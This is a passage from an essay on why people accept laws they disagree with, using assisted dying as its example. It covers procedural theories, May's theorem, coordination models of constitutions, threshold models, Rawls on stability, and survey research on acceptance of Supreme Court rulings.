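People argue about procedures as well as results. On assisted dying, one campaigner may want a referendum, another a vote in parliament, and another a ruling from a constitutional court. Waldron quotes an objection from Christiano, in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, that if every such dispute needs a higher procedure, nobody will be able "to stop the regress of procedures". A referendum on whether to hold a referendum would fail in the same way as the Obedience Act, because it would persuade only people who already accepted referendums.

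Some philosophers conclude that if people must insist on a disputed procedure anyway, they might as well insist on the right answer to the original question about assisted dying. Waldron replies that people have to set up some procedure, so they have to consider which one is best. He adds that considerations such as fairness and having a voice arise only because people disagree, and that anyone who addresses only the original question ignores them. He also says that Christiano hasn't shown that the regress is a problem.

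These replies explain why people should think about procedures, but they don't show why someone who wanted a different procedure should accept the one she got. In practice the regress usually stops when people reach a rule that they happen not to dispute. In Britain, for example, campaigners on both sides of the assisted dying debate have generally accepted that Parliament may change the law. Their acceptance owes more to British history than to any argument about equality. Hampshire admitted that procedures are a subject of political conflict, and could only suggest that people also settle that conflict by hearing both sides.

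Christiano also doubts that as much disagreement about justice is reasonable as Waldron supposes. This matters because Waldron claims, as Estlund explains in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, that people not only disagree about everything in politics but do so reasonably. If any disagreement were enough to rule out a principle, a single racist could prevent people from appealing to racial equality to justify a political system. But then somebody has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, using a standard that does not come from the procedure.

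### Why not toss a coin?

Suppose 60 people want to allow assisted dying and 40 want to forbid it. They could toss a coin, which would give both answers the same chance. The American philosopher David Estlund argues that this would be a perfectly good way to decide if fairness were all that mattered. Most people would be appalled by it, so they must want something more than fairness.

Estlund thinks people want a procedure that tends to find good answers. His theory, epistemic proceduralism, bases the authority of a democratic decision partly on how well the process finds out what is right. The process doesn't have to be right every time, but it must do better than chance, and people with very different outlooks must be able to accept that it does. This explains why voters should listen to evidence before they vote. But the claim that the process does better than chance faces the same problem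 as Raz's test, because the two sides of the assisted dying debate don't agree on how to measure success.

Another reply is that the result of a vote depends on people's opinions, while a coin toss treats those opinions equally only by giving them no weight. Waldron wants each opinion to have equal weight and as much weight as possible, which rules out the coin toss.

It doesn't so easily rule out a different lottery, in which everyone fills in a ballot and an official draws one to decide the matter. With 101 voters, each has about a 1% chance of deciding the result. Under majority rule, a voter decides the result if the other 100 split evenly, which would happen about 8% of the time if each of them were equally likely to vote either way. So majority rule gives people more influence when opinion is evenly divided and unpredictable. But if the same 40% lose every vote, they have no influence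 under majority rule, while the lottery would let them win 40% of the time. They could reasonably say that the lottery treats them better.

Waldron accepts that voting is sometimes the wrong method. Ronald Dworkin persuaded him that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them to throw overboard. Waldron thinks they may still vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave. But a vote for the second rule could amount to a vote to throw a particular passenger overboard.

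### What singles out majority rule

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May worked out exactly which conditions lead to majority rule. His theorem concerns a choice between two options. Each person votes for one of them or abstains, and a rule turns the votes into a win for one option or a tie. May imposed four conditions:

- **Decisiveness:** every possible combination of votes produces exactly one result, counting a tie as a result.
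- **Anonymity:** if two people swap their votes, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if everyone switches to the opposite option, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied and somebody moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose 40 people vote for a law, 40 vote against it and 20 abstain. If all the voters switched sides, the totals would be the same, so the result would have to stay the same. But by neutrality, the result would have to switch too, and only a tie satisfies both requirements. If one abstainer then decides to support the law, it wins by 41 votes to 40 by positive responsiveness, and further support can't make it lose. The same reasoning works for any other numbers.

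Other methods break at least one condition. A coin toss can give different results from the same votes, so it is not decisive. Giving doctors two votes each violates anonymity. A rule that keeps the existing law unless two thirds vote to change it violates neutrality.

May's theorem states these conditions precisely, but it doesn't show that anyone should accept them. An opponent may think it is much worse to permit wrongful killing than to forbid a justifiable death. She would then have a reason to reject neutrality on this subject and demand a two-thirds majority before the law changes.

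It also doesn't cover choices among three or more options. Suppose a parliament contains three groups of equal size:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ban | Dying patients only | Any suffering adult |
| Group 2 | Dying patients only | Any suffering adult | Ban |
| Group 3 | Any suffering adult | Ban | Dying patients only |

Group 3 might prefer a ban to a narrow law because it thinks a narrow law insults disabled people. Two of the three groups then prefer a ban to the narrow law, two prefer the narrow law to the broad one, and two prefer the broad law to a ban, so every option loses to another. If the speaker puts the ban against the narrow law first, the ban wins and then loses to the broad law. A different order would produce a different winner. Members who completely respect majority rule could still seriously disagree about the order of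 voting.

### Three judges and a ban

A similar problem can arise even when there are only two possible results. Imagine a constitution that lets the government ban a practice only if it causes serious harm and no lesser remedy exists. Three judges hear a challenge to a ban:

| | Does it cause serious harm? | Is there no lesser remedy? | Is the ban lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
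| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges think the practice causes serious harm, and two think no lesser remedy exists. Together these findings make the ban lawful, yet two judges think it is unlawful. Each judge has reasoned correctly from his own answers, and each column shows the majority view accurately. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager did much of the early work on it.

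The court has to choose whether to vote on the result or on each issue. If it votes on the result, the ban falls and each judge's overall view of the case gets equal weight. But the court can't explain the decision by combining its majority findings, because those findings imply the opposite. If it votes on each issue, the ban stands and the court can give future courts a coherent account of why, but the government can enforce a ban that two of the three judges consider unlawful.

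Both methods use majority voting, so an appeal to majority rule can't decide between them. The judges could vote on which method to use, but if each simply wanted his own view of the ban to prevail, Judges B and C would outvote Judge A in favour of voting on the result. This would just repeat the original vote. To choose on principle, they would have to decide whether it matters more for courts to explain themselves consistently or to avoid results that most of their members reject, and the votes on the ban give them no reason to prefer either aim.

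A parliament can face the same choice. A majority might believe that some patients are entitled to help in dying, and a different majority might believe that doctors could prevent abuse. Most members could still oppose a bill that depended on both claims.

### The value inside the procedure

Some defenders of democracy openly rely on a moral value. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starts from a principle of public equality, which requires a society to treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. Waldron defends voting on the assumption that each citizen's judgment deserves equal respect, and Habermas assumes that everyone affected may take part in his ideal debate as an equal. Hampshire tried to assume less by starting from how people weigh both sides of a question in private, but weighing both sides in private doesn't commit anyone to listening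 to opponents.

People who share a value may still disagree about what it requires. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, rejects the idea that disagreement alone obliges a democratic government to be neutral. He discusses the political theorist Charles Beitz, who thought that arguments for majority rule based on equal respect take too narrow a view of respect. Members of a minority might have equal votes but lose on schools, policing and language for fifty years to neighbours who never consider their interests. It would be strange to say they had received all the respect they were owed.

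The five-premise argument is partly right about where a procedure gets its authority. Citizens don't need a shared religion or a complete theory of justice to accept a fair procedure's authority, because the procedure can express a value they already hold. But it can't create that value. If someone thinks the votes of women or unbelievers should count for nothing, the fact that everyone's vote counted equally gives them no reason to obey.

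Far more people accept the thin principle that everyone deserves an equal say than agree about assisted dying. Both sides would complain if parliament refused to hear them or threw away their ballots, and each would expect the other to understand the complaint. But an opponent of assisted dying may sincerely accept this principle and still think that saving a patient's life matters more. Fairness gives her a reason to comply, though she may not think that reason is strong enough.

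## Could law hold as a convention that nobody thinks morally binding?

Some political scientists and philosophers think a whole legal order can hold because people expect one another to comply, even if nobody thinks the law morally binding. They reject the last premise of the five-premise argument, that people who comply only from fear, habit or advantage will stop when power shifts. Most drivers keep to their side of the road because they expect others to, and they need not think that side morally better. The rule survives changes of government, since a driver who ignores it is in danger whoever is in power. Similarly, an opponent of assisted dying who finds fairness too weak a reason to respect the vote may still comply because she expects everyone else to.

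Traffic is an easy case because a driver who breaks the convention risks a collision, whereas a president who ignores a court may get what he wants. People often say that institutions such as courts, federalism or the separation of powers constrain him, but Levinson (2011) objects that this leaves unexplained why he doesn't override those institutions. This is the same regress as with the Obedience Act, but about what people will do rather than what they ought to do.

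### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast makes the best-known attempt to stop this regress. He treats respect for rights as a coordination problem among citizens.

The simplest version has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first. He can respect both groups or abuse one or both, for example by seizing their property. Each group then decides whether to acquiesce or resist, without knowing what the other will do. The ruler needs the support of at least one group, so he stays in power and the abuse succeeds unless both resist.

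Suppose that when the ruler respects everyone, he gets 2 and each group gets 8. Abusing a group costs it 3 and gains him 2, and resistance costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If he abuses B, the results are:

| | B acquiesces | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A acquiesces | Ruler 4, A 8, B 5 | Ruler 4, A 8, B 4 |
| A resists | Ruler 4, A 7, B 5 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |

Whatever B does, A gets 8 by standing by and 7 by resisting, so A stands by. B can't win alone, so it gives in and keeps 5 instead of 4. The ruler gets 4, which is more than he would get by respecting both groups. If they play only once, he does best by abusing one of the groups.

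They can do better if they play repeatedly. Suppose each group expects the other's help against abuse only if it has helped the other in the past. If A now stands by while the ruler abuses B, it saves 1 today, but the ruler can take 3 from it in every later round. With these numbers, A does better by helping B as long as it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. The ruler expects both groups to resist, so he respects them both and gets 2 rather than 0.

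This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing his behaviour if the others don't change theirs. Weingast calls such limits on the ruler self-enforcing. Nobody in the example has to believe that abuse is wrong or that the ruler's promises bind him.

The repeated game also has worse equilibria. The ruler may abuse B forever while A does nothing, and B can't improve its position by resisting alone. The ruler can even pay A 1 out of what he takes, which leaves A with 9 and the ruler with 3, still more than he would get by behaving well. A has a selfish reason to refuse only if it thinks the ruler will later abuse it too. Weingast accepts that citizens find such problems hard to solve without help, because the groups are in different positions.

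A and B may also disagree about what counts as abuse. B may see a tax on B as robbery, while A sees it as a fair contribution. A constitution can help by setting a rule in advance, such as that the king may not tax without parliament's consent. If he breaks it, each group can see that and knows the other can too. This can work even if the constitution is unjust, as long as the rule is public and each group thinks it worth defending.

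Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, Charles II moved against the Whigs, his opponents in Parliament, with the Tories' support. His successor James II then turned on the Tories as well, and the two parties combined to drive him out. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not lawfully do, including suspending laws and raising taxes without Parliament. Weingast (2005) adds in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises. This fits his model, since a crisis may persuade A that it could be the next target.

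However, the settlement may have lasted for other reasons. Narizny (2016) re-examines the English case in *The Structural Basis of Democratic Pacts* and argues that such pacts tend to survive only when elites' economic interests are compatible with democracy. This is consistent with the model, because economic interests affect the payoffs, but it suggests that the written line mattered less than what the people on either side of it stood to gain.

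Rulers can also coordinate people. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs judges, police chiefs and election officials to break the rules together, and each will hesitate to go first. *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders* (Apolte, 2022) models how governments overcome this hesitation. They do so more easily where leaders are populists with public support, where officials are corrupt, and where the separation of powers is weak.

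### Law without police

Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no king or police. If a court outlawed a man for a killing, the victim's family and their allies had to enforce the judgment themselves. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) use a model to explain how such a system could deter wrongdoing.

A merchant has two regular customers. If he cheats one, she can stop buying from him, but he may not mind losing half his trade. If both stop, cheating is no longer profitable. But the second customer has to give up purchases she would like to make, and she will do so only if she expects the first to do the same for her. They also have to agree on what counts as cheating, and one may think that delivering a week late is fraud while the other thinks it is bad luck.

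Hadfield and Weingast argue that law helps people coordinate punishment by supplying a common way of classifying acts as wrongful or not. If customers can all find out how a court would classify a late delivery, they can boycott the same merchants at the same time without a central enforcer. Hadfield and Weingast think this explains several features people associate with law, such as generality, openness and stability. Stability matters, for example, because a customer who can't predict next month's classification has little reason to make sacrifices today to enforce the current one. They cite Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe as cases of legal order without a central enforcer.

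Ordinary people matter more in this model than in Hart's account, where it is enough for officials to accept the rule of recognition. A customer will join boycotts only if the shared classification protects her often enough. If she thinks late delivery is fraud and the court always excuses it, she helps protect other people but gets little protection herself. She can disagree with some rulings and still take part, but not if she disagrees with all the ones that matter to her.

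The American political theorist Russell Hardin applied similar reasoning to whole constitutions. In *Social Yes; Contract No*, Hardin (2014) prefers Hume's word "acquiescence" to the common description of a constitution as a contract, because the state enforces ordinary contracts and nobody stands outside a constitution to enforce it. Founding a constitution takes a massive act of coordination, and once it has lasted for a while, people usually do better by going along with it than by trying to organise a replacement. For example, an American may think it absurd that Wyoming has as many senators as California, and she could set up a fairer senate without being arrested, but other people would not take part in it.

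*Constitutional stability* (Ordeshook, 1992) argues that Hardin's idea explains better than the social contract how constitutions enforce themselves. The idea also stops Levinson's regress, because law ultimately rests on people expecting one another to keep following it. But this kind of stability doesn't depend on a constitution's merit. The American constitution coordinated people while it protected slavery, which gave the enslaved no reason to be grateful for that coordination.

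### How many believers does a law need?

In a large population, people watch what others do, and they differ in how many others they need to see act before they act themselves. Using the example of a riot, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she joined. Instigators have a threshold of zero, while respectable citizens may have one of 80% or 90%. The same idea can also apply to obeying the law.

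In a hypothetical group of 100 people, one complies whatever the others do. The next complies if at least 1 other person does, the next if at least 2 others do, and so on up to the last, who complies only if all 99 others do. If everyone complies, each person sees 99 others complying, so nobody has a reason to stop.

Now the unconditional complier quits. Everyone left can see only 98 others complying, so the person who needs 99 stops. The rest can then see only 97, so the person who needs 98 stops too, and this continues until nobody complies. The outcome depends heavily on who quits first. If the person who needs 50 others had quit instead, only the 49 people with higher thresholds would have followed, leaving the other 50 still complying.

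In a second group, 60 people comply unconditionally and each of the other 40 complies only if at least 50 others do. Compliance in this group is much more stable. If 49 of the 60 quit, each of the 40 still sees 11 unconditional compliers and 39 other conditional compliers, which makes exactly 50. If one more quits, all 40 stop, and compliance falls from 51 people to 10.

Restarting compliance is harder than keeping it going. Eleven committed people were enough to keep the 40 complying because the 40 were also reassuring one another. After the collapse they no longer do so, and none of them will comply again until 50 people are committed.

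The 60 might be people who believe that the law has moral authority. If so, a legal order could depend on that belief even though many citizens don't share it. The belief may also matter most when people are nervous. Suppose only 20 people are committed, and each of the other 80 will comply only if at least 50 others do. On an ordinary day everyone complies. But if a rumour spreads that everybody is about to stop, each of the 80 can count on only the 20 committed people, so all 80 stop. With 60 committed people, the others could have ignored the rumour. In the first group, a single committed person was enough to make it harmless, because she reassured the second person, who reassured the third, and so on. The number of committed people needed therefore depends on how cautious everyone else is.

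Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group less sensitive to small changes in its members' thresholds, so no country's law is likely to depend on one person. The example also counts everyone equally. People probably pay more attention to whether judges and army officers obey the law than to whether their neighbours do, so a few hundred committed officers may matter more than a million committed voters.

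The committed people don't need a moral theory. Someone who obeys the law out of habit, or because he can't imagine doing anything else, helps keep the others obeying just as well as someone who believes the law is morally binding, as long as he doesn't give way under pressure. Many of those who hold out probably do think they are doing what is right, but the example doesn't establish that.

### What happens when one side grows stronger

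Rawls thought that self-interest could not hold a society together for long. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he compares an agreement based on self-interest to a treaty between two hostile states. If the treaty is well drafted, neither state gains by breaking it, so both keep it. But each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

Rawls's example of a modus vivendi is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but whichever side became dominant would stop tolerating the other.

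Rawls contrasts a convention of this kind with an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with opposed outlooks each have their own moral reasons to support the same principles of justice. He imagines three citizens. One belongs to a religion that teaches toleration, another follows a liberal philosopher such as Kant or Mill, and the third has no wider doctrine but thinks that political values like fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. These citizens agree on principles, whereas Sunstein's judges may agree only on a result. Rawls then asks whether each group would still support the principles if it came to dominate society. The Catholics and Protestants in his example would not, but his three citizens would, as long as they didn't revise their views.

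Formal theorists reply that the comparison with a treaty is misleading. States gain and lose power for reasons outside a treaty, but in a democracy much of a party's power comes from the rules. Everyone who accepts elections knows the other side will sometimes win. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that the losers may accept defeat purely because they have a good enough chance of winning later.

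Suppose that being in office is worth 10 a year to a party and being in opposition is worth 4. If the party expects to be in office half the time, democracy is worth 7 a year to it on average. Trying to seize power permanently would bring it 10 a year if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 70%. An ordinary election defeat therefore gives the party no reason to rebel. Even if it expected to be in office only a sixth of the time, democracy would still be worth 5 a year to it, and the party would rebel only if its chance of success were above 50%.

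This is a good reply to Rawls about votes but not about force. If the generals side with the party and its chance of success rises to 90%, rebellion is worth 9 a year on average and democracy only 7. Whether the party rebels then depends on whether the rest of the country would resist together, as in Weingast's model, since such resistance would lower its chance of success again. Theorists sometimes say that a self-enforcing democracy survives any change in who holds power. This is largely true by definition, because a democracy that fell to such a change was not self-enforcing, so it doesn't answer Rawls's worry that real democracies might not meet the definition.

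### In defence of a truce

Some philosophers think Rawls was too hard on the modus vivendi. John Gray argues in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that people can live well in many incompatible ways, and that politics should help them coexist without expecting them to agree on principles of justice. David McCabe, in *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010), defends liberal institutions as a compromise that even people who don't share liberal ideals have reason to accept. John Horton thinks that every political settlement is provisional and that people support it from a mixture of motives.

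Gray also rejects Rawls's sharp line between principle and prudence. According to Ferrara, who is more sympathetic to Rawls, Gray thinks this line depends on the illusion that morality overrides everything else. Gray has a point about ordinary motives. A woman who puts up with a law she hates so that her children don't grow up in a civil war is being prudent, but it would be odd to call her merely selfish.

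Sala (2013), in *The place of unreasonable people beyond Rawls*, considers citizens who reject liberal principles outright. Rawls hoped they would gradually come to accept those principles. Sala proposes that they could support liberal institutions as a special kind of modus vivendi without giving up their views. This seems a realistic hope for an opponent of assisted dying who will never think her neighbours' view reasonable.

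But these writers allow people to have moral reasons for keeping the peace, so none of them is really defending law that nobody thinks morally binding. What they defend is more stable than the mere balance of interests that Rawls attacked. People who accept a truce of this kind can also come to believe in its terms. Catholics in the United States had lived under religious freedom since the eighteenth century, when the Church still taught that the state should ideally favour the true religion. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Rawls could fairly cite this as an example of what he hoped for, although it took a long time.

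### Is a moral consensus any safer?

Rawls assumed that people who support just institutions for moral reasons will keep doing so when power shifts. But he also thought that reasonable people honour fair terms provided they can rely on others to do the same. So the members of an overlapping consensus also have thresholds, and each needs some assurance that the others will comply.

In *The Fragility of Consensus*, Thrasher and Vallier (2013) argue that Rawls looked for this assurance in the wrong place. He expected citizens to reassure one another by debating basic political questions in terms they could all accept, which he called public reason. Thrasher and Vallier think this depends on more consensus than a diverse democracy is likely to have. A Catholic legislator who argues against assisted dying in purely secular terms may alarm her opponents, who suspect that she is hiding her real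 reasons. In *Political Stability in the Open Society* (2018), Thrasher and Vallier also argue that Rawls's ideal society is too static. They would keep constitutional rules fairly stable but let people experiment with other laws and institutions.

The economist and philosopher Hun Chung made the problem more precise in "The Instability of John Rawls's 'Stability for the Right Reasons'" (2019). He used game theory to argue that a very small number of people who refuse to comply can destabilize even Rawls's ideal society if the others lack full common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A citizen may be willing to act justly and believe that her neighbours are too. But if she thinks they might doubt her willingness, she has some reason to expect them to stop acting justly, and therefore to stop first.

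Chung's result weakens the contrast that Rawls wanted to draw, though it is about an idealised model and doesn't mean that actual democracies are about to collapse. Moral reasons make an order safer if they lead people, like the 60 in the threshold example, to comply even when others don't. If people act on them only when others do, a moral consensus can unravel in much the same way as a convention based on self-interest.

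### When losers would rather have no convention

Conventions work best when everyone prefers even their least favourite rule to no rule. Drivers, for example, all prefer either side of the road to chaos, even if they disagree about which side is better. But someone who regards assisted dying as murder may prefer legal uncertainty to a law permitting it, which was also a difficulty for Raz's test. If she does, other people's compliance with the new law gives her no reason to comply.

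A person who objects to one law still benefits from the rest of the legal order. The courts enforce her contracts and the police protect her house, and she could lose these protections in a general breakdown. But she can resist that law without bringing down the whole system. A nurse could pay her taxes, stop at red lights, and hide the drugs a patient had asked for. If enough people did this, the constitution would hold as a convention while the moral question remained unsettled.

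Legislators can make such resistance less likely by asking less of the losers. Econlib quotes Weingast's view that "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics" and that constitutions protecting what citizens hold dear are more likely to survive. A law that lets doctors refuse to take part lowers the stakes for doctors with objections, but much less for opponents concerned mainly about the patients. *Fractured Pluralism* makes the general point that where people disagree deeply enough, some may have a reason to rebel against any regime.

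Moral disputes also make it harder for citizens to restrain a ruler together. In Weingast's model, both groups of citizens have to recognise the same acts as abuse. An opponent of assisted dying may think the state abuses patients by letting doctors kill them, while a supporter may think it abuses them by making them go on suffering. They can still agree on a procedural rule, such as that elections must be held on time, and agree to resist together if the government breaks it.

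But a ruler who wants to postpone an election can offer one side a law it has always wanted. In the numerical example, he had to pay group A out of what he took from B. A ban on assisted dying would cost him almost nothing, and people who believe they are stopping murder could value it more than money. Hitler made an offer of this kind in March 1933, when he promised to respect the rights of the churches, and the Catholic Centre Party voted to let him make laws without parliament.

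## Do people accept rulings that offend their moral convictions?

A legal order is safer if many people comply even when others don't. Surveys and experiments can partly show whether the losers in a moral dispute do this. The American political scientist James Gibson points out that institutions don't need legitimacy while their policies please people. The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who object to a decision, especially on moral grounds.

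### Everyday laws

The best-known study of why people comply is the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, to ask how often they broke the laws against speeding, illegal parking, littering, noise, drunk driving and shoplifting. Tyler measured perceived legitimacy by asking whether people felt obliged to obey the law and how far they supported the police and courts. Those who scored higher on legitimacy said they broke the law less often, even after he controlled for their fear of punishment and their moral views. People who had dealt with the police or courts also thought better of those institutions if they felt fairly treated, even when they didn't get the result they wanted.

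In the Chicago study, people's belief that an offence was morally wrong predicted compliance better than perceived legitimacy did. For most participants both motives favoured compliance, since few people think offences such as shoplifting are morally required. The study therefore can't show what happens when conscience and law conflict, but it suggests that people would then lack the stronger of their two motives to comply.

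In 2017, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research that followed Tyler's. They accepted that people who report fair treatment also tend to report more trust and compliance, but found little evidence that fair treatment causes either. Someone brought up to respect authority may see the police as fair, trust the courts and keep to the speed limit, even if the way police treat people has no effect on trust or compliance. Interviewing her twice shows which of her answers came first, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because her respect for authority influences her answers both times.

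Random assignment avoids this problem. In a trial published in 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues gave some police officers in three American cities 40 hours of training in fair treatment, then assigned trained and untrained officers to 120 high-crime areas. The trained officers made far fewer arrests, and crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the other areas. But residents didn't rate the police as significantly more legitimate. These results favor the training but fit poorly with Tyler's explanation that fair treatment works by making authorities seem more legitimate.

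### Unwelcome decisions

Gibson raised a similar doubt about the US Supreme Court in 1989. He analysed a survey that asked whether people would accept a ruling that let an unpopular political group demonstrate, and concluded that their views about the fairness of the Court's procedures did not influence their answers. Tyler and Rasinski reanalysed his data in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* and disagreed. They allowed for an indirect effect, in which people who think the procedures are fair come to see the Court as legitimate and therefore accept its rulings. Comparing people who see the Court as equally legitimate would not reveal this effect.

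The reanalysis shows the data are compatible with Tyler's theory, but a single survey can't establish the order of events. People who already admire the Court may assume its procedures are fair.

*Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence 2005) reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey. It tested whether people's willingness to accept an objectionable policy depended on the legitimacy of the institution behind it, party loyalty, belief in the rule of law, or what they stood to gain. Legitimacy made people more willing to accept the policy, while party loyalty had little influence. The Supreme Court was better than Congress at turning legitimacy into acceptance.

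We would expect this if many people treat a court's decision as a reason to comply regardless of its content. But people give up nothing by telling an interviewer they would accept a decision, and they can dislike a policy without thinking it morally wrong.

### The Oregon case

In the mid-2000s Oregon was the only American state that let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who wanted to end their lives. The federal government tried to stop this, and *Gonzales v. Oregon* reached the Supreme Court. A grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives two predictions of how the public would react. Many earlier studies implied that people would accept the decision because they thought the Court's procedures were fair. More recent work implied that people who saw the outcome as a moral matter would care very little about due process.

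Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues surveyed a national sample of adults before the ruling and again afterwards. They asked people how far they saw assisted dying as a moral question, rather than assuming that everyone did. *Moral and religious convictions* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) lists typical items, such as how far an attitude is "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right and wrong", usually answered on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". A separate item asks how far the attitude reflects religious beliefs. In the Oregon sample of about 650 people, the two measures correlated at 0.32, so they shared only about 10% of their variance (0.32 squared).

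Before the ruling, people with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the Court less to make the right decision, while people with stronger religious convictions trusted it more.

On 17 January 2006 the Court ruled six to three for Oregon. It held that a 1970 federal drug law did not give the attorney general the power to forbid these prescriptions, according to Pew Research Center's *Supreme Court’s Decision in Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). The justices did not consider whether Oregon's law was constitutional, as The Christian Century's *Assisted-suicide law gets key victory* (2006) noted.

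Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle reported the follow-up in "Limits on Legitimacy" (2009). Among people with strong moral convictions, whether the ruling went their way was the best predictor of whether they accepted it, and how legitimate they had thought the Court beforehand was a much weaker predictor. Skitka and colleagues also found that the ruling raised the Court's perceived legitimacy among people who morally supported assisted suicide and lowered it among those who morally opposed it.

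This finding weakens the case that courts can calm a moral dispute by ruling narrowly. The justices had ruled only on who could regulate Oregon's doctors, much as the English judges left Tony Nicklinson's case to Parliament. Moral opponents of assisted suicide still thought less of the Court afterwards. Some may not have known how narrow the ruling was, but knowing might not have changed their view, because the ruling still let doctors in Oregon prescribe the drugs.

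Religious conviction worked differently. People with strong religious convictions opposed the decision, but it did not change how legitimate they thought the Court was. Skitka and colleagues suggest that religious beliefs depend more on authority than moral ones do. If religious leaders announced that eating pork was now allowed, many of their followers would probably start eating it, whereas someone who thinks meat-eating is morally wrong wouldn't care what any authority said. Religious people might also have trusted the Court at first because they expected to win, but then their opinion of it should have fallen when they lost. The result is consistent with a belief that God wants people to respect lawful government, although the researchers didn't ask about that. Many people also score high on both moral and religious conviction, so the two attitudes may pull the same person in different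 directions.

### When should researchers ask about fairness?

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen had found something similar in 2000, when Americans argued over whether Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, should stay with relatives in Miami or return to his father. Federal agents seized the boy from the relatives' house, and he later went back to Cuba. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a national sample before and after these events. If people had strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged, how fair they had earlier thought the government was being hardly affected their reaction to the outcome.

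Napier and Tyler (2008) re-examined this evidence and argued that fairness mattered even to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their original analysis in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*. The findings depend heavily on when researchers ask about fairness. A woman who has just lost may call the hearing unfair because she lost, so her answer will match her anger at the outcome even if the hearing did nothing to cause that anger. Skitka and Mullen therefore rely on answers given before the decision, and these answers had little or no effect on people's later judgments. They accept that the early answers sometimes predict how fair people later think the procedure was.

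Early answers have a weakness too, because people give them before they have seen the whole procedure. Someone might expect a fair process and then watch armed agents enter a family home before dawn. If her opinion of the government then falls, her earlier answer will look irrelevant even though she cares a great deal about fairness. The evidence supports the claim in the title of Skitka and Mullen's reply that moral convictions often override concerns about procedural fairness, but it doesn't show that they always do.

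Almost all of this research measures what people say. One exception is an experiment by Mullen and Janice Nadler, which the blog post *Moral Convictions Can Limit Political Legitimacy* (2011) describes. After reading about a legal decision they thought morally wrong, people were more likely to cheat on a task and less likely to return a pen that the experimenter had asked them to give back. Keeping a pen is much less serious than defying a court, but it was unrelated to the decision, so the result suggests that moral anger at one ruling can weaken people's respect for other rules, at least for an hour or so. If the effect is general, a nurse who resists the law on assisted dying would find it harder than it seems to respect all the other laws.

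### What people think their neighbours think

A ruling might also make people more likely to comply by changing what they believe about one another. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied such changes in belief around the time of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the June 2015 decision that let same-sex couples marry throughout the United States. In their experiment, described in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, more than 1,600 people read an article about the coming decision. Some read that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read a less favourable forecast. According to *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, the favourable forecast increased both people's own support and the support they thought other Americans felt.

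Tankard and Paluck then followed 1,063 people through five surveys, from March 2015 until four weeks after the real decision. This time, people's own opinions stayed much the same, but they now believed more of their fellow citizens supported same-sex marriage, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* There was no comparison group, because everyone in the country experienced the ruling, so other events that summer may have contributed. But the panel is probably the better guide to what happens outside an experiment, where people have more than a few minutes to react.

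If perceived norms generally move in this way, a court can help sustain a convention without persuading anybody that it is right. Someone who complies only if half her neighbours do may start complying because a ruling makes her think they will. She still has her moral objection, which could lead her to stop complying if she learned she had overestimated her neighbours' support.

The reaction may also depend on who made the decision. Eric Hehman and colleagues compared anti-gay bias across the US states before and after same-sex marriage became legal. Bias fell faster after legalisation in the states that had acted locally, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that changed only because of the Supreme Court, bias had been falling but rose after the ruling, according to Inverse. People on the losing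 side may find a decision harder to accept when it comes from outside their own community. But these 15 states were also already more conservative, and the same people might have reacted just as badly to a vote in their own legislature. Hehman suspected that the backlash had since faded.

### The Supreme Court after 2022

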